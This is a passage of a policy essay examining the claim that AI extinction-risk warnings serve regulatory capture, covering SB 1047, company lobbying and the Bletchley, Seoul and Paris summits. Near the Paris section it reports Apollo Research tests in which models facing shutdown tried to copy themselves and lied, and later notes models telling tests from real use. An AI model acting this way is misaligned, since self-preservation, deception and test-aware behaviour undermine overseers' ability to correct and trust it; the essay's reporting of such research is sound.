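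Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made a third accusation. She called the belief in extinction risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies use to promote products and shore up their position. She and others argue that the companies gain when discussion of hypothetical disasters draws attention away from copyright theft and lost jobs. On this account, companies do not need strict new laws and may prefer none.

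In the same weeks, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A fixed share takes the same proportion from large and small developers, so it would not shut out smaller competitors. But LeCun's worry had some basis, because the experts also wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future models. Altman had gone further in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable systems.

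The quarrel did little visible damage to friendships among the field's leading scientists. Ng posted a photograph from a party for Hinton's retirement from Google. LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio and wrote that people who disagree about important things can still be good friends. A doctoral student whom a famous scientist called an unwitting lobbyist would have had fewer such friendships to rely on.

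### What SB 1047 required

California soon provided a test. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the final text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the bill covered two kinds of model until 2027, when a state agency could begin to adjust the compute thresholds:

- models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than 100 million dollars;
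- covered models that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. They also included comparable harm from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also let the state's Attorney General sue and protected whistleblowers.

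SB 1047 would not have covered any model that existed in June 2024. The most advanced ones had used roughly a tenth of the required computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The committee's staff also denied that the bill created a licensing regime or exorbitant costs for startups. The bill's sponsors claimed that it would help small firms. One of them, Economic Security California Action, complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, according to material collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The spring 2024 versions of the bill therefore required transparent prices and banned price discrimination.

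Open-source developers had a better case against the bill than startups did. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for training a covered model. The committee's staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. They cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. Those examples amount to about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the leaked figure. A stranger could therefore change a downloaded model at trivial cost while its developer stayed responsible. Legislators narrowed the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled, but they kept the duty to consider what others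 might do with a modified model.

### Who fought the bill

Most of the largest companies fought SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it, or at least stayed quiet, if they were using fear of extinction to win rules that only they could afford. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE" on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. The company wanted federal rules instead. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California’s AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reported its warning of "broad and significant" implications for American competitiveness. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's firm, had written to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would put arbitrary obstacles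 in the way of a competitive industry. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds young startups, all had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

| Party | Position on SB 1047 | Ties and interests in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against; wanted federal rules | Developer of frontier AI |
| Google | Against | Developer of frontier AI |
| Meta | Against | Developer of frontier AI; releases open models |
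| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then leaned in favour | Developer of frontier AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Invests in AI companies |
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | Emeritus professor, Toronto; left Google in 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | For | Professor, Montreal |
| Stuart Russell | For | Professor, Berkeley |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Professor, Stanford; founder of a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz |
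| Andrew Ng | Against | Adjunct professor, Stanford; runs a fund that starts AI companies |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Professor, New York University; chief AI scientist at Meta |

Anthropic is a partial exception, because it became more supportive of the bill after Wiener accepted several of its amendments. The bill became less strict between June and August. It now required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance", and to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance rather than a certification under penalty of perjury. A company hoping to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for a weaker law.

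Trade associations were blunter than OpenAI. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) of 23 August, a coalition of them told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. They preferred a national approach and cited the voluntary commitments that many of their members had made to the White House. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had requested a veto on 22 August, before the final votes, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The number of registered opponents had grown from nine in the spring to nineteen in June, including the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association. Some business groups oppose any new liability, so I would not assume that every group on that list had a considered view of AI.

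Ng's version of the charge could still be right if the companies wanted a federal barrier, which they could influence more easily than one set in Sacramento. Altman's 2023 testimony fits this. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passage, and Wiener said he was acting because Congress had been so slow. Holding out for a federal law instead of the state bill, which was about to pass, would have left the companies without either law for the time being.

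LeCun's prediction also failed in this case. He had said that the scientists' warnings would serve the companies, but legislators and campaigners used them against the companies. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, quoted the extinction statement in support of the bill. The committee's analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of extinction and wrote that their industry had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Meanwhile, the industry used the capture argument against the bill. Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by large technology companies, argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest incumbents.

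Whittaker's version fits the companies' conduct better, because it predicts public warnings and resistance to binding law. But it doesn't easily explain where the bill came from. In that version, talk of extinction was supposed to keep legislators away from the companies, yet it produced a bill that both houses passed, by 48 votes to 16 and 30 to 9, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in Kris Yotam's wiki.

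Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to the exemption that kept small firms out of the law. He argued that because the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous.

The table also shows that Li, Ng and LeCun, the three who opposed the bill, had closer commercial ties than the three who supported it, which is awkward for anyone who suspects academics of serving industry. Those ties do not refute the opponents. Li's startup, for example, does not affect the merit of her argument that the bill would harm university research because professors and students depend on open models. Academics who supported the bill also had something to gain, since it planned a public computing cluster for research, CalCompute, which even Chamber of Progress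 praised.

### When companies began to ask for rules

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a framework, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. Li was one of the group's three leaders. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it later that month.

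In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt startups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. Amodei had the stronger argument about startups, because a law can hardly shut out small competitors if it exempts them. However, a different law in every state would eventually burden a growing startup.

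A better version of Sacks's charge concerns large competitors. Anthropic already published safety procedures of the kind that SB 53 requires, so the law cost it little and obliged its more secretive rivals to catch up. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it works whether or not the rule is good.

Most of the early political money went toward fighting strict AI laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president, giving in his own name) and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It started with more than 100 million dollars and set out to defeat candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written a bill on frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the bill when the governor signed it in December 2025, while asking for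 a federal law. One leading developer, Anthropic, did pay to promote regulation. In February 2026 it gave 20 million dollars, about a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with, to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want safeguards.

The regulatory-capture accusation fits 2026 better than 2024. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending Californian bills. Lehane wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that OpenAI intended to use it. Malone News gave the essay considerable attention. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed a bill that would not have covered any model then in existence.

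Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published five principles for legislation. Hot Air's hostile column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists some of them. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block internal training as well as commercial release. SB 1047, which Anthropic had helped to soften in 2024, had no such system of prior permission, so Anthropic was now asking for something stronger.

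Hot Air attributes Amodei's change of position to self-interest. Anthropic had just sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and could afford any audit. Amodei may instead have become more worried as the systems improved, and his change of position fits both explanations. The details of the rules a company supports would be better evidence. A company seeking advantage would be expected to ask for rules it already meets, with thresholds low enough to catch small rivals and enforcement by auditors it knows, while a worried company would be expected to accept rules that hurt it. Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), which would bind the leaders first, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But a speed limit might also suit a company that is already ahead.

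Many accusers had by then stopped claiming that the companies were lying. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most doomers in the field are sincere, but accuses them of wanting to be permanent gatekeepers. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, former congressman Kinzinger takes the danger seriously but finds it convenient that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei within a single day. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, reports that the investor Michael Burry dismisses the warnings as "hype and puffery", and replies that a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist. She would rather ask who could afford to comply, which is also a more useful question because readers can answer it from the text of a bill.

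### The money behind the researchers

In a related complaint about donors rather than companies, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt that concern about existential risk is a top-down movement funded by a few billionaires from effective altruism. Money from the movement does reach researchers and policy staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding an institute that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Safety groups with such backing supported SB 1047, and the bill's registered supporters included student groups at Harvard and MIT.

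Weiss-Blatt's total of $1.6 billion should be interpreted carefully. According to her own notes, about two fifths of it is a single $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute, much of which is held as an endowment rather than spent on research. About $780 million more comes from Open Philanthropy grants, and two of the three grant categories she adds up cover global catastrophes in general, not only AI.

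Her evidence is stronger on the proposals that funded groups made. The Center for AI Safety, she reports, once proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 operations. That is a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold, and it would have outlawed Llama 2, which Meta had released in 2023. Another group wanted to prohibit the release of open models trained with 10^25 operations. LeCun was right, then, that some people who feared extinction wanted to prevent the release of open models. But the demands she lists came from nonprofit groups, and Meta, the large company that stood to lose the most from them, opposed even the much milder SB 1047.

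Some donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, have a stake in an AI company, which is a harder problem. Hot Air charges that, because of such ties, outside auditors would be Anthropic's friends and relations. The worry about auditors is reasonable, and legislators could address it by barring any auditor whose funders own shares in the company being audited. The claim that Amodei and his associates created the whole field of AI safety is wrong, since the field is much older than Anthropic.

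A grant from such a donor is a weaker tie for a university researcher than a salary from Anthropic, but it is still a tie. If researchers became more worried after they received the money, or suppressed findings their donors disliked, that would be evidence of influence. The fact that worried donors fund worried researchers is not enough, because donors look for people who already agree with them.

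### Alexander's rebuttal and the tobacco comparison

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answered the accusations with three claims. He thinks that together they show every version of the accusation is clearly false.

Alexander first claims that experts without company ties are just as worried as company staff. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control at 10 per cent or more. He also cites Hinton, Bengio and people who left companies at great expense, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked 2 million dollars in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This is strong evidence that the worry does not originate in corporate marketing, but Alexander is careless with details. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio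 was affiliated with a major AI company, just after mentioning that Hinton quit his job at Google. He also quotes Bengio as saying that he regretted his life's work, which sounds very like the BBC headline that Bengio disowned. And nothing he cites compares company staff with outsiders closely enough to show that they are *equally* worried.

His second claim is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence and strategy in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race and hoped developers would cooperate. He then hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley says Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Amodei is unlikely to have invented a fear in 2013 to protect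 a company he founded in 2021.

Altman is a more difficult case. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His September 2024 essay about the coming "intelligence age" did not mention extinction. His warnings had faded as his company grew and as California considered a law that would bind it. If warnings were good for business, they should have become stronger. Still, an early belief cannot explain why a company favours one rule over another in 2026. Amodei may have been sincere since 2013 and still favour the laws that burden Anthropic least.

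Alexander's third claim is that the plots, if real, would be incredibly dumb. There is evidence for this. Kinzinger traces much of the public anger about data centres to the industry's frightening predictions. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction, which would be odd if they were trying to scare the public. He also cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. But people do pursue dumb strategies, and this one did not obviously fail, since Anthropic warned of catastrophe all year and then sold its shares at an enormous price.

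All three claims argue against a conspiracy, but the best case for regulatory capture doesn't require one. Nicolas Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026) begins with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of disputing the evidence against smoking. He argues that AI executives do the reverse, talking about future harms to make present ones look small. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the words of the extinction statement, praised voluntary rules in the United States seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably didn't need a secret meeting, and says they used the story because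 they saw it was powerful.

The comparison with tobacco fails because cigarette companies cast doubt on a danger that independent researchers had found, whereas many independent researchers are at least as alarmed about extinction from AI as the executives are. Kayser-Bril also writes that US government documents, such as those from 2016, never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. However, the October 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* did mention that people might lose control of AI and go extinct, although it advised that such fears should have little effect on policy.

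The AI Act is also poor evidence of a successful diversion, because it kept its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. Weiss-Blatt even blames the same warnings for making the Act too strict, which suggests that neither she nor Kayser-Bril has measured the warnings' effect.

### What the charge leaves for academics

The evidence contradicts the claim that companies made up the danger. Amodei was worried in 2013; OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047; and many people with nothing to sell are afraid. LeCun's milder claim, that sincere warnings help large companies, holds when the warnings lead to rules that only large companies can bear. In 2024 they led to a bill with a high threshold, and most of the large companies opposed it. Since September 2026 the leading developers have been asking for laws on audits and government vetoes, and how far LeCun was right will depend on the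 final texts of those laws.

A professor without company ties gains nothing from a barrier to entry, so the accusation of regulatory capture gives no reason to doubt her honesty or her estimate of the risk. She should still look closely at the policies she endorses, given the possibility of capture. Richard Ngo, a researcher who takes existential risk seriously, admitted in a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe* that advocates of regulation had not thought much about how capture might undermine their aim. A professor who signs a letter for licensing could also say which developers it should exempt and who should pay the inspectors.

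Academics who support regulation have been in a more awkward position since 2024. When OpenAI and Google were fighting SB 1047, a supporter of the bill could point to their opposition as proof that she was not doing their work. By December 2026 Amodei and Altman were asking for regulation in language close to Bengio's, which made it easier for a suspicious colleague to mistake an independent scientist for a company's ally. Lobbying records cannot show how often this happens. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson calls the panic regulatory capture dressed up as the apocalypse. Like other attacks of that autumn, his hardly targets academics. The only one in his programme notes is the philosopher William MacAskill, who appears there as a leader of effective altruism.

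## Government decisions before and after the 2025 Paris summit

Governments decide which dangers go into official texts, which institutes test for them and which scientists they consult. Between November 2023 and February 2025 they held three international summits on AI, in Britain, South Korea and France, and signed a text at each. The texts' coverage of catastrophe and loss of control shows fairly exactly how much governments recognized concern about existential risk, and how much of that recognition they later withdrew.

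### What governments signed at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They said this harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that it was hard to predict because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

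The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, so even at the high point of official concern, governments endorsed a weaker claim than the one Hinton and Bengio had signed in May 2023. Some governments were also hedging. On the summit's opening day, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked in a London speech whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. France also signed the declaration, but it was playing down the same risks at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank.

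Ministers went further on loss of control at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces what they signed. Leaders of ten countries and the EU first agreed on a short declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The signatories included the United States, Britain, France and India, but not China.

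At Seoul, 16 companies made their own promises to publish safety frameworks before the French summit, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set thresholds above which it considered a severe risk intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep risks below them, it would not develop or release the model. The promises were voluntary, but the host governments counted them as a success, and UK officials called the agreement a world first in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More companies had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the British government's page on the commitments.

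### What they left out in Paris

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Severe risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons | Nothing |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Evading oversight, deception, self-replication | Nothing |
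| Main follow-up | Shared research on frontier AI safety; more summits | Thresholds for severe risk | A platform for public-interest AI; work on energy and jobs |

The Paris statement does mention safety, though some accounts claim otherwise. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments made there. They also list "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among their priorities. But the only risks they specifically promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". Their other concerns are jobs, energy, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries.

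The Paris signatories also did not mention a scientific report on AI safety that ministers had promised to support, and referred instead to a separate scientific panel that the United Nations was planning. At Seoul, the ministers had said they looked forward to the report's final version, due before the French summit, and resolved to help produce more. Bengio and his co-authors delivered the final version on time.

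Of the 29 Bletchley signatories, 23 also signed in Paris. They did not retract the earlier warning, and a government may sign a host's text without sharing all of the host's priorities. The Paris statement is therefore good evidence that catastrophic risk had dropped off the agenda, but much weaker evidence that all these governments had stopped believing in it. The outright dismissals came in remarks by the organisers and the American delegation.

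### From "safety" to "action"

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy on AI, says in a podcast on Audioboom that France volunteered to host the summit. Bouverot has a doctorate in AI and used to run the mobile-phone industry's international association. Before becoming envoy, she co-chaired a government commission on AI that reported to Macron in March 2024, almost a year before the summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the commission largely dismissed the risks as hype and made the regulatory-capture accusation, suggesting that others were using the risks to justify barriers to entry that benefited already dominant companies.

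The French government had its own commercial interest. It had lobbied alongside Mistral, a French AI company, for softer rules in the EU's AI Act. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses France of having been captured by Mistral and repeats the point that one of the company's co-founders used to work with Macron. This argument is about as strong as the French commission's suspicion of American companies. The motive is clear enough in both cases, but it does not show that anyone's view of the danger is wrong.

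France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Bouverot explained on the same podcast, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From safety to action*, that the word "safety" tends to focus attention on the risks. In The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*, she says the organisers did not want to talk "only about the risks" when there was also a real opportunity.

Safety became one of five themes, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The sessions ran in parallel, so a minister attending one on jobs could easily miss the discussion of safety. The organisers left the possibility of AI escaping human control off the agenda. "There's no evidence of that risk today," Bouverot said before the summit. She described the period around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment". According to *AI Action Summit*,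 an account by the British technology trade association techUK, she told delegates in her opening address that they needed to move from science fiction to real-world applications.

Bouverot's "no evidence" was too strong, although she was right that nobody had seen an AI system escape control. Two months earlier, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, had given several leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Some tried and failed to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked why. The test showed some of the behaviour that ministers had described at Seoul, but it was artificial and doesn't show that the models could get away, or that they would try in ordinary use.

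Her change of emphasis also had academic support. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended the Bletchley summit, thought its focus on existential risk was "really problematic", and other researchers on present harms felt that it had drowned out their work. But Stuart Russell of Berkeley complained that the French were downgrading safety so they could move ahead quickly. Governments were shifting from the priorities of some academics to those of others, rather than simply ceasing to listen to academics.

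Present harms received little more attention either. Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to mobilise 200 billion across Europe. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Google's chief executive told the hall that the biggest risk could be missing out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI-risk researcher who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of current harms was "notably muted".

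### Vance's speech and two refusals

J. D. Vance, the US vice president, spoke on 11 February for about fifteen minutes, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the subject that had given the first summit its name. The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, also includes the line that newspapers repeated most: the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*.

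Vance also used the regulatory-capture argument. In a recording on Dailymotion, he tells leaders that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation very often already have an advantage in the market. He says that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whom the rules would benefit. That is a sensible question, but the most recent American case did not fit his description. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047 six months earlier.

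Vance's speech was only partly hostile to safety. Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and had no obvious reason to flatter the administration, noted in *Emergency blog post* that Vance also said safety could not be thrown aside entirely. He thought this was in some respects a stronger acknowledgement than anything in the leaked draft of the summit statement.

The United States and Britain then refused to sign. A British spokesman said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. On its face, this was a complaint that the text was too weak. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, still said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments must avoid it under all circumstances. Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected a less principled reason for Britain's refusal,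 writing in a post that Zvi quotes that the country was falling back on not annoying the Americans.

The US reasons for not signing the summit declaration are known only from secondhand accounts. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US delegation objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the United States had earlier insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

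If the Times was right, the Americans got only one of their three demands. The final text omits existential risk, but it refers to the United Nations several times and includes a paragraph on AI and energy. The French organisers had their own reasons for leaving out existential risk, so the Times report is evidence that American officials disliked the subject, but not that they removed it.

### Four readings of the summit

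Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted with the outcome in Paris. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) sees a chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all". He argues that policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a term broad enough to placate the doomers while they worked on real problems. The risks he considers real are that AI helps amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, spreads disinformation or strengthens cyberattacks, and he wanted governments to keep testing for them.

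MacCarthy names no official who was embarrassed, so his account of motives is a guess. He also exaggerates when he claims that the Seoul summit dealt almost only with safety, since the ministers gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections. He disagrees with worried scientists less than his title suggests. He accepts that AI could help someone kill many people, and rejects only the idea that a system might do so, or take power, without a person directing it.

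Zvi draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He thinks the summit turned into coordination *against* safety, and that Vance's policy would get everyone killed. They also disagree about the refusals to sign. MacCarthy thought the two governments had missed an opportunity to confirm the change of direction, while Zvi thought the text was so bad that Britain was right to refuse. His outrage makes him unreliable on details. He condemned the statement based on the leaked draft, which he said ignored even previous commitments, but the signatories of the final text noted those commitments.

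In her CSIS analysis, Laura Caroli is more measured. She describes a "narrative shift" away from risk management, but says motivated people continued to discuss safety far from the main stage. Many of the companies that had made commitments at Seoul had published their frameworks more or less on schedule, but none presented them at the summit, and they used the stage for new products instead. The frameworks were the most concrete results of the earlier meetings, but the governments that had asked for them showed little interest.

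In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), a set of interviews, the political theorist Rob Reich attributes the shift to French ambition, the open-source movement, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds the American election. Neither mentions a discovery that made loss of control less likely, and Reich warns that companies were expecting far more powerful systems soon. If they are right about the causes, the summit gave academics no scientific reason to think less of colleagues' work on existential risk.

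### The International AI Safety Report

While the summits changed, a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio was still officially commissioned to study the dangers of AI. The governments at the Bletchley summit had asked for an assessment of the science, roughly as governments do for climate change, and Britain chose Bengio to chair it. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say over its content. About a hundred people took part. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025.

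This arrangement matters for academics' standing because governments nominated the advisers, so a finding in the report could not easily be dismissed as the private obsession of a few laboratories or donors. The authors also had to accommodate people who disagreed with Bengio, so they treated loss of control cautiously. They use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In the 2025 edition they reported broad agreement that existing systems could not bring this about, but found experts deeply divided about the future. Some thought the scenario implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

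The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, again concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed to escape human control. It added that systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. This makes tests less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

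The *International AI Safety Report* therefore gave official recognition to a disagreement among scientists. It did not endorse high estimates of p(doom), and Bouverot could have cited its conclusions about existing systems in her defence, but not to support calling the whole subject science fiction, because the report treated loss of control as an open question that deserved research.

The report's official standing did not guarantee it a prominent place at the summit. In his article for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. In a post at the time, he said the discussion was in a small hotel room away from the venue. Caroli saw Bengio talking about the risks of frontier models at many side events. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford gave the keynote in the main hall. She had opposed SB 1047 and wanted governments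 to follow "science, not science fiction". Afterwards Bengio said that the summit had missed the opportunity to take the risks seriously.

This is a loss of influence for academics, but a limited one. Bengio remained chair and produced another edition. Li was also a distinguished AI scientist, so organisers who wanted academic authority for a more optimistic message could find it without discrediting anyone.

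### New names for the institutes, and a summit in India

Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test new models. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and its examples included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. MacCarthy welcomed the change because he thought the institute had always worked on such practical risks and that its old name had misled people.

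If MacCarthy is right about the earlier work, the new name changed little except the institute's reputation. The institute signed a new agreement with Anthropic at the same time, and in the summer of 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on a subject close to the centre of the worry about losing control of AI. Academics could therefore still apply to the institute for money to work on a subject associated with "safety", even though its name now included "security".

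The American institute's stated purpose changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with people who, he said, had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre was still to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The government rejected a political programme it associated with the word "safety" but kept much of the technical work.

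After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits. India hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised worried researchers not to try to steer it back to Bletchley's goals. He expected that combining extreme risks with diversity, inclusion and present harms would produce weak texts and more friction between the people who cared about each. He wanted the countries with the most advanced models to hold separate security talks, which he argued would also seem less threatening to the Trump administration.

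Scientists meanwhile gained a new official body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to which the Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* covers a discussion around its launch. Participants included Bouverot, the Indian government's chief scientific adviser, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, who is a member of the panel. The panel covers more than loss of control, so it does not replace Bengio's report, but it shows that some of the governments that had lost interest in extinction risk still wanted scientific advice on AI.

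### September 2026

President Trump was still dismissive in mid-September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He rejected guardrails on AI in general, according to Axios in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Within two weeks, his government was nevertheless making agreements about very powerful AI.

On 25 September, after Trump had met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel is useful whether the concern is runaway systems, hackers or a misunderstanding between two armies, and the different names leave open whether the two governments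 were worried about the same risk.

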